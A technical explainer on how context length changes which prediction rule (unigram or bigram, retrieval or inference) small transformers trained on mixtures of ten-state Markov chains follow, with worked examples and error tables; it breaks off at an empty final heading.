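# How context length changes the prediction rule used by transformers trained on mixtures of Markov chains

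## The task, the models and the basic terms

A transformer is the kind of neural network used in today's large language models. Training sets its weights, the numbers it uses to compute an output from its context, which is the sequence it has received so far. The weights stay fixed after training, but predictions often get better as the context gets longer. Researchers call this improvement in-context learning.

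It is hard to study how context changes a transformer's predictions in ordinary language, because nobody can write down the correct probability of the next word. Several groups therefore train small transformers on random sequences from a fixed collection of Markov chains, simple random processes whose correct next-step probabilities are known exactly. In these networks, extra context can change the rule that the predictions match, as well as making them sharper. Early in a sequence, a network's output may match a rule that identifies one of the chains from training. Later, with the same weights, its output may match a rule that only counts what has happened in the context. Where in the sequence does this change happen, and why there?

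### Markov chains

A Markov chain moves at random among a set of states, and the probability of each next state depends only on the current one. For example, a simple weather model might have two states, dry and wet. After a dry day, the next day is dry with probability 0.9 and wet with probability 0.1. After a wet day, each has probability 0.5. These four probabilities form the chain's transition matrix $T$. Its entry $T_{ij}$ is the probability of going from state $i$ to state $j$, so each row sums to one.

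If the chain runs for long enough, the share of time it spends in each state settles down. In the toy model five days in six are dry. These long-run shares form the stationary distribution $\pi$, which one more step of the chain leaves unchanged:

$$\pi_j = \sum_i \pi_i T_{ij}.$$

The stationary distribution contains less information than the matrix. A second climate in which every day is dry with probability 5/6, whatever the weather the day before, would have the same stationary distribution as the first. Someone could tell the two climates apart within a few weeks or months by counting which kind of day follows which, but never by counting only dry and wet days.

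### Training on a finite mixture

Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, built their training data from a set of $K$ ten-state chains, with $K$ set to each power of two from 4 to 2,048. They drew every row of each transition matrix independently from a flat Dirichlet distribution, under which all lists of ten probabilities that sum to one are equally likely. The entries average 0.1, but the largest in a row averages about 0.29 and the smallest about 0.01. The $K$ matrices stayed fixed throughout training.

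To make each training sequence, Park and colleagues pick a chain from the set, draw a first state from its stationary distribution and run the chain until the sequence has 512 states. The network gets no label identifying the chain. Each training step uses 128 new sequences, and a run of 107,978 steps uses nearly 14 million sequences, or about 7 billion states. Almost certainly no sequence repeats, so memorising sequences would not help the network. But the chains do recur, and the network can store their transition matrices in its weights.

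Some chains recur much more often than others because their frequencies also come from a flat Dirichlet draw. At $K = 2{,}048$, the average chain supplies about 6,700 sequences over a run, while the rarest is expected to supply about three. Park and colleagues report that the precise frequencies had no interesting effect on their results.

The training objective is the same as for language models. At each position the network outputs a probability for every state, and the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the state that came next. At each training step, an optimiser adjusts the weights to lower the average loss. A network that always gave each of the ten states probability 0.1 would have a loss of 2.30 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms). Because the chains are random, even a predictor that knew the true transition matrix would have an average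 loss of about 1.93 nats. The most that learning can reduce the average loss, compared with uniform guessing, is therefore less than 0.4 nats per prediction.

The design combines two earlier approaches. In 2023, Raventós and colleagues trained transformers on a limited set of linear regression problems and varied the size of the set. In 2024, Edelman and colleagues used Markov chains, with a new chain for every sequence. Using a finite set of Markov chains keeps the sequential structure while allowing the diversity of the training data to be adjusted. *Understanding the Transient Nature of In-Context Learning*, a 2024 NeurIPS workshop paper, used the same kind of mixture to study why the ability to predict new chains can fade during training.

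### Inside a two-layer transformer

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) repeated the experiment with a very similar network and wrote out its equations. Each state in the sequence enters the network as a vector of 64 numbers. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running total kept separately at each position. Every later part of the network computes something from the current total and adds the result to it. Because the parts add to the total rather than overwrite it, a late part can directly use the output of an early one.

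An attention layer moves information between positions. For position $n$ it computes a score $s_{ni}$ for every position $i$ up to and including $n$, and converts the scores into weights

$$A_{ni} = \frac{e^{s_{ni}}}{\sum_{j \le n} e^{s_{nj}}},$$

which are positive and sum to one. It then takes the vectors at those positions, passes each through a learned linear map, and adds their weighted average to the residual stream at $n$. The score comes from a comparison between a "query" vector computed at $n$ and a "key" vector computed at $i$, and it also depends on the distance between the two positions. Depending on what training does to these maps, a layer may put nearly all its weight on the state just before the current one, or on positions whose content matches, or spread the weight evenly over everything so far. An even spread amounts to taking an average over the context, and an average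 of states is a count in disguise.

The feedforward layer (also called a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP) works on one position at a time and cannot read the others. It expands the position's 64 numbers to 256, applies a nonlinear function to each, and compresses the result back to 64. If the vector already mixes information from several positions, the layer can transform it in ways that a weighted average cannot.

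Both groups use two layers, each with attention followed by a feedforward network, and then a linear map that yields ten scores, which are normalised into probabilities. Two layers is a minimum for this work, because when Gibson and colleagues trained a one-layer version, its predictions never matched the rules that depend on which state follows which. The network is also small enough that storing many chains would use much of its capacity. Their description adds up to about 91,000 weights, and each chain has 90 free numbers (nine per row), so a thousand chains have about as many free numbers as the network has weights.

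### How the experiments differ

The two Markov chain studies are close but not identical.

| | Park and colleagues | Gibson and colleagues, main map |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chains, $K$ | 4 to 2,048 | 8 to 1,024 |
| States per chain, $m$ | 10 | 10 |
| Training sequence length, $L$ | 512 | 256 |
| Training steps | 107,978 | 1,000,000 |
| Frequency of chains in training | unequal | equal |
| Context used in the test | 400 states, unless varied | average over all positions up to 256 |

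The last row matters most for a question about context length. The main map of Gibson and colleagues blends predictions made after five states with those made after 250, so if a model changed rules partway through the sequence, the map would show only something between the two rules. Park and colleagues test at one long context length by default and vary it in separate experiments.

A sequence length of 1,024 also appears in the paper by Gibson and colleagues, mostly for simplified networks that make a single prediction at the end of a fixed-length sequence. One remark in the main text associates 1,024 with training at every position, but the paper's list of notation gives 256 as the typical length for that kind of training, and the map is based on 256.

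*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) describes a general version of this setup, in which a network is trained on a finite number of tasks drawn from a distribution and tested on both those tasks and new draws. The paper studies three settings. The closest to Markov chains uses urns that each hold balls of several types in fixed proportions, and a sequence is a series of independent draws from one urn. The other two are linear regression, where the network continues a list of inputs and noisy outputs, and classification, where it labels a noisy copy of an item that appeared earlier in the sequence. None of the three has transitions to count, so the results bear on whether a network recognises familiar tasks or works from the context alone, but not on whether it uses single states or pairs.

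The letter $N$ stands for the number of chains in the first of these papers, the sequence length in the second and the number of training steps in the third.

### Measuring a prediction

All three groups need a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and the usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same states it is

$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_j P_j \log \frac{P_j}{Q_j}.$$

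The KL divergence between two distributions is zero when they are the same and positive otherwise. Suppose a wet day is equally likely to be followed by a wet or a dry day, but a forecaster gives dry a probability of 0.9. The divergence of the forecast from the truth is 0.37 nats, while the divergence of the truth from the forecast is 0.51 nats. The order therefore matters, and the papers do not all use the same one.

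Park and colleagues apply the measure to whole transition matrices. They take a test chain with matrix $T^*$ and feed the network sequences from it that end in each of the ten states in turn. The prediction after a sequence that ends in state $i$ becomes row $i$ of an estimated matrix $\hat{T}$. The score is the divergence between corresponding rows, weighted by how often the test chain visits each state:

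$$\sum_i \pi^*_i \sum_j \hat{T}_{ij} \log \frac{\hat{T}_{ij}}{T^*_{ij}}.$$

They average this over 30 test chains. For reference, a network that ignored its input and gave every state probability 0.1 would score roughly 0.53. Gibson and colleagues instead base their map on comparisons between the network's output and each candidate rule's output, with the rule's output as the first argument, so the raw numbers in the two papers can't be compared directly.

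The networks are tested on seen chains, whose transition matrices belong to the training set, and unseen chains, whose matrices are newly drawn from the same flat Dirichlet distribution. The papers call these in-distribution and out-of-distribution, though the second name is a little misleading because both kinds of matrix come from the same distribution. A network that scores well on both must be getting the transition probabilities from the context, while one that scores well only on seen chains is relying on stored matrices.

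This reasoning would fail if the training set usually contained a chain very similar to the new one. With ten states, it usually does not. Park and colleagues found that the training matrix nearest to a new chain's matrix is a worse estimate of that matrix than the simple average of all the training matrices.

### Three axes, and what a phase is

The experiments vary the context length $t$, the number of training steps and the number of chains $K$. Increasing $t$ gives the same weights more input. Increasing the number of training steps means using a later saved copy of the network from the same training run. Changing $K$ means training a new network from scratch on a different set of chains.

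A researcher can change the context length $t$ at test time, but changing the training sequence length $L$ requires a new training run. Each training sequence contains a prediction at every context length below $L$. A model trained with $L = 512$ has therefore already made predictions from 400 states, so a poor test score at that length cannot be explained by unfamiliarity with the length. $L$ also determines the mix of context lengths in the training loss. About 80% of the predictions in a 512-state sequence come after more than 100 states, compared with about 60% in a 256-state sequence, so training on longer sequences gives more weight to rules that predict well from long contexts.

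Park and colleagues use "phase" for a continuous range of experimental settings in which one rule, specified in advance, accounts for the network's predictions. They consider four candidate rules. Each rule either retrieves stored chains or uses the context alone, and each relies on counts of either single states or pairs of states. The term "phase" comes from physics, but here it doesn't imply a thermodynamic transition. Some boundaries between phases are abrupt, while others are gradual. Along the gradual ones, a weighted blend of rules fits the network's output better than any single rule.

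This definition of a phase depends only on a network's outputs, so two networks could be in the same phase while computing their predictions differently. Gibson and colleagues therefore also measured the attention weights, and found that the attention patterns change at roughly the same boundaries as the predictions.

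## Four ways to predict the next state

Suppose a network is given the states $x_1, \dots, x_t$ and must assign a probability to each possible next state. The best prediction is the row for the current state, $x_t$, in the transition matrix that generated the sequence. The network isn't given this matrix, so it can use only the context and what training has stored in its weights.

The four candidate rules of Park and colleagues differ in what they count and how they use the counts. Unigram statistics count how often each state has occurred, and bigram statistics count how often each state has followed each other state. A retrieval rule uses the counts to identify chains from the training set, then predicts with their stored matrices. An inference rule calculates probabilities from the counts alone. Gibson and colleagues call retrieval "Mem" (memorising) and inference "Gen" (generalising).

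| | Counts of single states | Counts of adjacent pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise stored chains | unigram retrieval (1-Mem) | bigram retrieval (2-Mem) |
| Estimate from the context alone | unigram inference (1-Gen) | bigram inference (2-Gen) |

### The retrieval rules

Let $T^{(k)}$ be the matrix of training chain $k$, $\pi^{(k)}$ its stationary distribution and $p_k$ the share of training sequences that come from it. Both retrieval rules begin by giving each chain a likelihood, which measures how probable the context would be if that chain had produced it. Bigram retrieval multiplies the probabilities of the transitions that occurred:

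$$\mathcal{L}_B(k) = \pi^{(k)}_{x_1} \prod_{s=2}^{t} T^{(k)}_{x_{s-1}x_s}.$$

The factor in front is for the first state, which has no predecessor. Park and colleagues leave that term undefined, and Gibson and colleagues write it out. Unigram retrieval uses only the stationary distribution:

$$\mathcal{L}_U(k) = \prod_{s=1}^{t} \pi^{(k)}_{x_s}.$$

This would be the correct probability if the states were independent draws. They aren't, so the unigram likelihood is only an approximation.

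Each rule then converts its likelihoods into weights and averages the stored matrices:

$$w_k = \frac{p_k\,\mathcal{L}(k)}{\sum_l p_l\,\mathcal{L}(l)}, \qquad P(x_{t+1}=j) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, T^{(k)}_{x_t j}.$$

The weight $w_k$ is the posterior probability of chain $k$, meaning its probability given the context. Park and colleagues call the retrieval "fuzzy" because several chains can share the weight. If one chain gets nearly all of it, the prediction is essentially that chain's row for the current state.

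Counting triples or longer runs of states would not improve on this, because the bigram likelihood is the exact probability of the whole sequence and depends only on the first state and the number of times each transition occurred. Gibson and colleagues prove a related result for predictors that ignore the training set. With a long context, the best predictor that looks at the last two states gives the same probabilities as the best one that looks only at the last.

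### The inference rules

Unigram inference predicts each state in proportion to how often it has occurred. If state $j$ has occurred $n_j$ times,

$$P(x_{t+1}=j) = \frac{n_j}{t}.$$

The current state makes no difference to this prediction, except that it adds one to its own count.

Bigram inference looks only at what followed earlier visits to the current state. Let $i$ be the current state, $c_{ij}$ the number of times the context has moved from $i$ to $j$, and $c_i$ the total number of observed moves out of $i$. With $m$ possible states,

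$$P(x_{t+1}=j) = \frac{c_{ij}+1}{c_i+m}.$$

(The original formula uses $k$ for both the number of states and a position in the sequence.) The added 1 is a pseudo-count, equivalent to one imaginary move from $i$ to each state. Without it, a transition that had not yet occurred would get probability zero, and the loss would be infinite if it then occurred. In a ten-state chain, the average state has been visited about 40 times after 400 steps, so the ten imaginary moves from it still make up about a fifth of the total.

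Gibson and colleagues also add a pseudo-count to unigram inference, which makes it $(n_j+1)/(t+m)$. The 1 is a convenience here, because nobody has a simple formula for how the stationary distributions of random matrices are spread. With ten states, these distributions are fairly close to uniform. A typical stationary probability differs from 0.1 by about 0.03, compared with about 0.09 for a typical transition probability. A larger pseudo-count would therefore suit short contexts better.

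### A worked example

Suppose the training set holds three equally common chains on the states A, B and C. With rows and columns in that order, their matrices are

$$T^{(1)}=\begin{pmatrix}0.1&0.8&0.1\\0.8&0.1&0.1\\0.45&0.45&0.1\end{pmatrix},\quad
T^{(2)}=\begin{pmatrix}0.1&0.1&0.8\\0.8&0.1&0.1\\0.1&0.8&0.1\end{pmatrix},\quad
T^{(3)}=\begin{pmatrix}0.2&0.2&0.6\\0.2&0.2&0.6\\0.2&0.2&0.6\end{pmatrix}.$$

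Chain 1 mostly alternates between A and B, and its stationary distribution is (0.45, 0.45, 0.10). Chain 2 tends to cycle from A to C to B and back to A, and spends a third of its time in each state. In Chain 3, the next state doesn't depend on the current one, and the chain spends 60% of its time in C.

Chain 1 produces the context A B A B C A B A. The true probabilities for the next state are the first row of $T^{(1)}$: 0.1 for A, 0.8 for B and 0.1 for C.

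The context contains four As, three Bs and one C, so unigram inference gives the next state a probability of 0.5 of being A, 0.375 of being B and 0.125 of being C. A is the most likely prediction, even though A has never followed A in the context.

For bigram inference, A has three observed successors and all of them are B. With the pseudo-counts, the probabilities are 1/6, 4/6 and 1/6.

Unigram retrieval compares the same four As, three Bs and one C with the three stationary distributions:

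$$\mathcal{L}_U(1)=0.45^7\times 0.1\approx 3.7\times10^{-4},\quad \mathcal{L}_U(2)=(1/3)^8\approx 1.5\times10^{-4},\quad \mathcal{L}_U(3)=0.2^7\times0.6\approx 7.7\times10^{-6}.$$

The weights are 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01. Averaging the three chains' first rows with these weights gives B a probability of 0.59, nearly all of it from chain 1.

Bigram retrieval scores each chain on the seven transitions AB, BA, AB, BC, CA, AB and BA. Chain 1 scores $0.45\times0.8^5\times0.1\times0.45\approx6.6\times10^{-3}$. Chains 2 and 3 score about $2.1\times10^{-6}$ and $7.7\times10^{-6}$, so chain 1 has a weight of 0.9985 after eight states.

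| Rule | A | B | C | KL divergence from the true row (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unigram inference | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.55 |
| Unigram retrieval | 0.10 | 0.59 | 0.31 | 0.17 |
| Bigram inference | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Bigram retrieval | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 | less than 0.0001 |

With other chains or a different context length, the middle two rules could easily swap places. Bigram retrieval does so well here partly because the right chain is in the training set. Suppose the same eight states had come from a new chain that moves from A to A, B and C with probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. The four predictions would be the same, but bigram inference would now have a smaller error than bigram retrieval, 0.06 nats against 0.12. A longer context would bring bigram inference closer to the new chain's row, while bigram retrieval's prediction would not change as long as chain 1 remained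 the best match in the training set.

### Predicting transitions without looking at order

Unigram retrieval gives B a probability of 0.59 after A, even though it never checks what follows A in the context, because it uses the counts only to identify the chain and takes the transition probabilities from the stored matrix. With a hundred states from chain 1 instead of eight, the unigram weight on chain 1 would typically exceed 99%, and the prediction after A would be very close to the true row. More generally, Gibson and colleagues note that unigram and bigram retrieval give identical predictions once the posterior concentrates on the right chain.

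However, unigram retrieval cannot distinguish chains that share a stationary distribution, like the two climates in the weather example. A fourth training chain that stayed in A or B with probability 0.8, but otherwise resembled chain 1, would also have the stationary distribution (0.45, 0.45, 0.10). Unigram retrieval would average its matrix with chain 1's, however long the context, and predict probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10 after A, which is no better than using the long-run frequencies alone. Randomly drawn matrices will not have exactly the same stationary distribution, but some pairs come close.

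The unigram likelihood is a product with one factor per state, so the order of the states doesn't affect it. If the example is shuffled into B B A A C B A A, which still ends in A, the probability of B stays at 0.59 under unigram retrieval and 0.375 under unigram inference. But A is now followed twice by A and once by C, so under bigram inference the probability of B falls from 0.67 to 0.17. Bigram retrieval now puts 87% of its weight on chain 2, which is the wrong chain, and gives C a probability of 0.73. If a shuffle also changes the last state, unigram retrieval uses a different row of the same weighted average of matrices. Park and colleagues use this difference between the unigram and bigram methods to test which statistics a trained network depends on.

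They also see a parallel in language models. Min and colleagues found in 2022 that a model shown worked examples with the wrong labels can do almost as well as one shown the right labels. If the examples mainly help the model identify a task it already knows, wrong labels may do little harm. Unigram retrieval is a simple case where that explanation is true by construction.

Park and colleagues tried two more rules. Both weight the training chains as the retrieval rules do, one by unigrams and the other by bigrams, but they predict with each chain's stationary distribution instead of its transition matrix. They therefore don't use the most useful part of what the network has stored. In the example, the unigram version gives 0.41, 0.41 and 0.17. Neither rule added much when Park and colleagues fitted weighted blends of rules to the networks' outputs, so they kept the original four. The unigram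 version contributed a little when $K$ was large, but it overlapped with unigram inference. The overlap makes sense because a large enough set of stationary distributions can be averaged to match almost any histogram.

### One formula, two priors

Retrieval and inference look like different kinds of computation, but both bigram rules follow from the same formula. A Bayesian predictor starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the transition matrices that might be in play. It updates the prior using the context and then averages the possible matrices:

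$$P(x_{t+1}=j) = \int P(T \mid x_1,\dots,x_t)\; T_{x_t j}\; dT.$$

The discrete prior puts probability $p_k$ on each of the $K$ training matrices and zero on everything else. With this prior, the integral becomes a sum and the result is bigram retrieval. Retrieval fails on unseen chains because a matrix that starts with probability zero still has probability zero after any amount of context.

The continuous prior is the flat Dirichlet distribution from which the training matrices were drawn. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, work out what happens in this case. Before any data, all possible versions of row $i$ are equally likely. The observed moves out of $i$ have probability $\prod_j T_{ij}^{c_{ij}}$, so the posterior for the row is proportional to this product. That is another Dirichlet distribution, with parameters $c_{i1}+1,\dots,c_{im}+1$,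 and its average is

$$\mathbb{E}[T_{ij}\mid x_1,\dots,x_t] = \frac{c_{ij}+1}{c_i+m}.$$

This is bigram inference, and the pseudo-count of 1 corresponds to the flat prior. In the worked example, (1/6, 4/6, 1/6) is the average first row over all three-state matrices, each weighted by the probability it gives the seven transitions.

The derivation ignores the first state, which carries a little information about the chain if it comes from the stationary distribution, as it does in most of these experiments. Edelman and colleagues note that the effect of this omission becomes negligible as the context grows. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (Yan, Yang and Zhong, 2026) starts each sequence in a uniformly random state, so the omission has no effect there. The paper also describes the two ways of predicting as one formula applied to either the training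 set or the full space of tasks.

Bigram retrieval therefore has the lowest possible average loss on seen chains, and bigram inference has the lowest possible on newly drawn ones, apart from the first-state detail. Gibson and colleagues derive the unigram rules from the same formula, using the unigram likelihood instead. There is less reason to call these rules optimal, because that likelihood treats the states as independent.

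This clears up a disagreement about whether in-context learning is Bayesian. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) found that networks trained on few linear regression problems used the regression version of retrieval, averaging the stored solutions weighted by how well each fitted the examples. Networks trained on many problems matched ridge regression, a standard method that uses only the examples in the context. The switch happened between about 16,000 and 33,000 problems. Raventós and colleagues note that ridge regression is itself the Bayesian answer if the prior is a Gaussian distribution over all possible problems, and they call the networks non-Bayesian only with respect to the distribution of training problems.

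Bigram inference is non-Bayesian only in that sense. Wurgaft and colleagues argue that the useful question is which assumptions make a prediction rule Bayesian, and Park and colleagues likewise treat both retrieval and inference as Bayesian. This mostly settles the argument over the word, but it doesn't explain an earlier result from Raventós and colleagues. Their networks saw only a finite set of problems during training, but when that set was large enough, they behaved as if they had the continuous prior, even though the discrete prior would have given a lower training loss.

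## How much context each rule needs

Bigram retrieval is the best rule for seen chains, and bigram inference is the best for unseen ones, whether the context holds five states or five hundred. More context changes how much better they do than the other rules and which of those rules comes closest.

Except where a study is cited, the figures in this section were calculated for this report from the rules' definitions. They describe ideal predictors with unlimited memory, not trained networks, and assume ten states, flat Dirichlet rows and equally common training chains. "Error" means the KL divergence of the prediction from the true next-state probabilities, averaged over chains and contexts. It equals the predictor's loss minus the minimum possible loss of 1.93 nats. The errors of the inference rules should be accurate to about 0.01 nats. The errors of the retrieval rules come from rougher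 approximations and are accurate to about one significant figure.

As a baseline, a predictor that always gives each state probability 0.1 has an error of 0.37 nats. A rule with a larger error predicts worse than one that ignores the context.

### Recognising a stored chain

How different are two random chains? If $p$ and $q$ are independent rows from a flat Dirichlet distribution over $m$ states, the expected divergence between them has a simple form:

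$$\mathbb{E}\,[D(p \,\|\, q)] = 1 - \frac{1}{m}.$$

With ten states this is 0.9 nats, so each transition that chain 1 produces lowers another chain's log-likelihood, relative to chain 1's, by 0.9 on average. If this rate held for all $K-1$ wrong chains, the right one would outweigh them combined after about $\ln K / 0.9$ transitions, which is 5 for $K = 64$ and 8 or 9 for $K = 2{,}048$.

This estimate is too optimistic because some wrong chains will fit the context well by luck. The posterior adds up likelihoods, not their logarithms, so a few lucky chains can outweigh hundreds of ordinary ones. The probability that a wrong chain gives to a single observed transition averages 0.1, but its typical value (the geometric mean) is only 0.059. The typical value for the right chain is 0.145. For each transition, the right chain's advantage is therefore $\ln(0.145/0.059) = 0.9$ nats over a typical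 wrong chain, but only $\ln(0.145/0.1) = 0.37$ nats over the average of the wrong chains.

This estimate extends to longer contexts because the average likelihood of a context over all random chains equals the probability that bigram inference gives it. Both average over the flat Dirichlet prior. The wrong chains' average likelihood therefore falls relative to the right chain's at each step, and the log of the ratio changes by the error of bigram inference, which starts at 0.37 nats and slowly shrinks. The right chain begins to outweigh all the wrong ones combined when these errors add up to $\ln K$. This takes about 12 transitions for $K = 64$ and about 22 for $K = 2{,}048$, more than twice the simple estimates.

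The running total is the mutual information between the transition matrix and the context, meaning the number of nats of information that the context gives about the matrix. Picking one chain out of $K$ takes $\ln K$ nats, so no other rule could reliably identify the chain from a much shorter context. *Optimal prediction of Markov chains with and without spectral gap* (Han, Jana and Wu, 2021) uses the same link between prediction and data compression, where the worst-case total error is called redundancy.

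On a seen chain, the total loss of bigram retrieval exceeds that of a predictor using the true transition matrix by at most $\ln K$, however long the sequence. This is because the retrieval rule's mixture of stored chains gives the sequence at least $1/K$ of the probability that the right chain gives it. For $K = 2{,}048$, the limit is 7.6 nats, or 0.015 nats per prediction when spread over 512 states. Nearly all of the excess loss occurs in the first few dozen positions.

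If the chains are not equally common, $\ln K$ becomes $\ln(1/p_k)$, where $p_k$ is the frequency of chain $k$. In Park and colleagues' experiments, this makes little difference for the average sequence but a large difference for the rarest chains. At $K = 2{,}048$, the rarest chain has an expected frequency of about one in four million, so recognising it would take about 50 transitions rather than 22.

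Unigram retrieval works from much weaker evidence. The stationary distributions of two random ten-state chains differ by only about 0.09 nats. The simple estimate gives 46 states for $K = 64$ and 85 for $K = 2{,}048$. Again the close rivals make this too low. The stationary distributions are spread out about as much as draws from a Dirichlet distribution whose parameters add up to 100. With that approximation, the information from $t$ states is

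$$4.5\,\ln\!\left(1 + \frac{t}{100}\right) \text{ nats},$$

where 4.5 is half the number of free probabilities. It reaches $\ln 64$ after about 150 states and $\ln 2{,}048$ after about 450. The second figure is close to the whole length of the training sequences that Park and colleagues used. In a typical sequence from their most diverse training set, a network restricted to unigram retrieval would still be unsure of the chain near the end.

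Gibson and colleagues computed the losses of the ideal rules numerically for $K = 128$. Bigram retrieval came close to its limit at around 100 states and unigram retrieval at around 1,000. These lengths are greater than the ones calculated above, which mark the earlier point where the information reaches $\ln K$. At that point, the right chain has only just become as probable as the competing chains in many contexts, and eliminating the remaining error requires a context a few times longer.

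### Estimating a chain from the context

In bigram inference, each visit to a state gives one draw from that state's row of the transition matrix. Han and colleagues cite the standard result that the best achievable error in estimating $m$ probabilities from a large number $n$ of independent draws is close to $(m-1)/2n$. With ten possible states, this is $4.5/n$. After a context of 400 states, the current state has had about 40 earlier visits, so the error is about 0.11 nats.

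The formula holds only for large $n$, and 40 is not quite large enough. With flat Dirichlet rows the average error can be calculated exactly. It is

$$r(n) = \ln(n+10) - \mathbb{E}\,[\ln(c+1)] - 1.929,$$

where $c$ is the number of times that the state about to occur has already followed the current one in $n$ visits.

| Earlier visits to the current state, $n$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
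| Error of bigram inference (nats) | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.08 |

The error is approximately $4.5/(n + 12.5)$, which is within about 4% of the exact value throughout the table. The prior has the same effect as about a dozen visits to each state, so it keeps the error low at first, but early visits improve the prediction slowly. Reducing the error to 0.01 nats takes over 400 visits per state, or more than 4,000 states of context. Gibson and colleagues likewise found that bigram inference becomes comparable to bigram retrieval only at around 10,000 states.

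This calculation treats visits to a state as independent draws spread fairly evenly over the context. That assumption fails badly for some Markov chains, such as one that stays in one half of its states for hundreds of steps and then crosses to the other half, where the counts are still empty. Han and colleagues proved that in the worst case, with three or more states, such chains raise the best achievable error by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the context length. They also proved that the extra factor disappears for a class of chains in which the influence of past states fades quickly enough. Their proof covers only reversible chains, which look the same run backwards, and random matrices are not reversible. But in random ten-state chains this influence fades very quickly. The second-largest eigenvalue of the transition matrix, which measures how much of the influence survives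 each step, is typically about 0.3 in size, so the calculation should be close for these chains.

Unigram inference has a limit that no amount of context removes, because it ignores the current state. Its remaining error is the information that the current state carries about the next one:

$$\sum_{i,j} \pi_i T_{ij} \ln \frac{T_{ij}}{\pi_j}.$$

Gibson and colleagues point out that this is zero only if the next state does not depend on the current one. For random ten-state chains it averages about 0.33 nats, barely better than the 0.37 of uniform guessing. With Gibson and colleagues' pseudo-count of 1, unigram inference is worse than uniform guessing at short context lengths, with an error of about 0.44 nats after both 5 and 20 states. A pseudo-count of about 10 would fix this, but the error would still fall only from 0.37 to 0.34 nats over 400 states.

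The error of bigram inference falls below the 0.33 limit after about 16 states. Even with fewer states, bigram inference has a lower average error than any unigram rule using the same unseen context, because it is the optimal rule for new chains. So if a network ever matches unigram inference, it can't be because the context is too short for counting pairs to help.

The next table gives the errors on seen chains. The last two columns also apply to unseen chains, because the inference rules don't use the training set.

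| Context length | Bigram retrieval, $K=64$ | Bigram retrieval, $K=2{,}048$ | Unigram retrieval, $K=64$ | Unigram retrieval, $K=2{,}048$ | Bigram inference | Unigram inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.3 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| 100 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| 400 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.34 |

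After five states, the rules predict about equally well, with two exceptions. Bigram retrieval from a small training set is already better, and unigram inference is worse because its pseudo-count is unsuitable. By 100 states, the bigram rules, which use pairs of consecutive states, predict far better than the unigram rules.

Unigram retrieval and bigram inference are closer in accuracy. For $K = 2{,}048$, bigram inference is more accurate at all four context lengths. For $K = 64$, it is slightly more accurate at 20 and 100 states and less accurate at 400. Once unigram retrieval has found the right chain, its error falls quickly, while the error of bigram inference shrinks only in proportion to $1/t$.

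Gibson and colleagues also found a switch between these two rules, both as $K$ grows and as the sequence lengthens. They describe it as a shift from identifying the chain, when there are few chains or short sequences, to estimating its statistics, when there are many chains or long sequences. This fits the table for the number of chains, but seems to be the wrong way round for sequence length, at least at $K = 128$. By their figures, unigram retrieval nears its limit at around 1,000 states, when bigram inference is still far from its limit, so a very long context should favour retrieval.

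### Why retrieval gets worse on new chains

On an unseen chain, more context makes bigram retrieval put more weight on the stored transition matrix that best fits the context. That matrix might predict well enough if it were close to the true one, but with ten states it usually isn't.

Park and colleagues, who found that the average matrix was a better match than the nearest one, repeated the comparison for different numbers of states, with 30 random seeds. When chains had only a few states, the nearest matrix was the better match. As the number of states rose, the distance to the nearest matrix grew quickly, while the distance to the average stayed roughly constant. Changing the number of matrices in the set made only a mild difference.

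A stored matrix usually predicts a new ten-state chain poorly because the matrix has 90 free numbers and must match the chain in all ten rows at once. One that matches well in two or three rows will usually be far off in the others. These mismatches can greatly increase the loss, because a random row contains several very small probabilities, and the new chain may make those moves often. The average matrix has about 0.1 in every entry, so its predictions are never very good or very bad.

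The distance from a new chain to the nearest stored chain can be estimated from the probability that a random chain falls within a given divergence of the new one. This distance is about 0.6 nats for $K = 64$ and about 0.5 for $K = 2{,}048$. The nearest chain is therefore closer than a random one, which is 0.9 nats away, but farther than the average of all chains, which is 0.37 away. The training set would need a million chains or more for the nearest chain to do as well as the average, hundreds of times as many as the largest set in these experiments.

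The error of bigram retrieval rises later when the training set contains more chains. With $K = 2{,}048$, hundreds of stored chains are still plausible after five states, and their weighted average is almost the same as the average over all possible chains. Bigram retrieval therefore predicts nearly as well as bigram inference at first, with an error of about 0.36 nats. The error climbs to between 0.5 and 0.6 only after about 20 states, when few chains remain plausible. With $K = 64$, there are too few chains for their weighted average to match the average over all possible chains as closely, so the error is already about 0.4 after five states and reaches about 0.6 after 20.

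On a new chain, unigram retrieval deteriorates later but ends up worse. It eventually picks the stored chain with the most similar stationary distribution, but the two chains' transition matrices otherwise have little in common. Its error approaches 0.8 nats or more, although with many stored chains this takes a context of several hundred states.

These numbers differ from those in Park and colleagues' plots because their score computes the divergence in the other direction, from the model's prediction to the truth. The change makes some rules look noticeably worse.

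| Prediction | Divergence of prediction from truth, as used here | Divergence as Park and colleagues measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| Unigram inference, unlimited context | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Bigram inference, 400 states | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Nearest stored chain, $K = 64$ | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Nearest stored chain, $K = 2{,}048$ | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The nearest stored chain predicts worse than uniform guessing in both columns, but in the second column the gap is small for $K = 2{,}048$. By that column's measure, a network that retrieves the wrong chain from a large training set would look only slightly worse than one that ignores its input. Only the first column corresponds to the training loss.

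### Weighing the two possibilities

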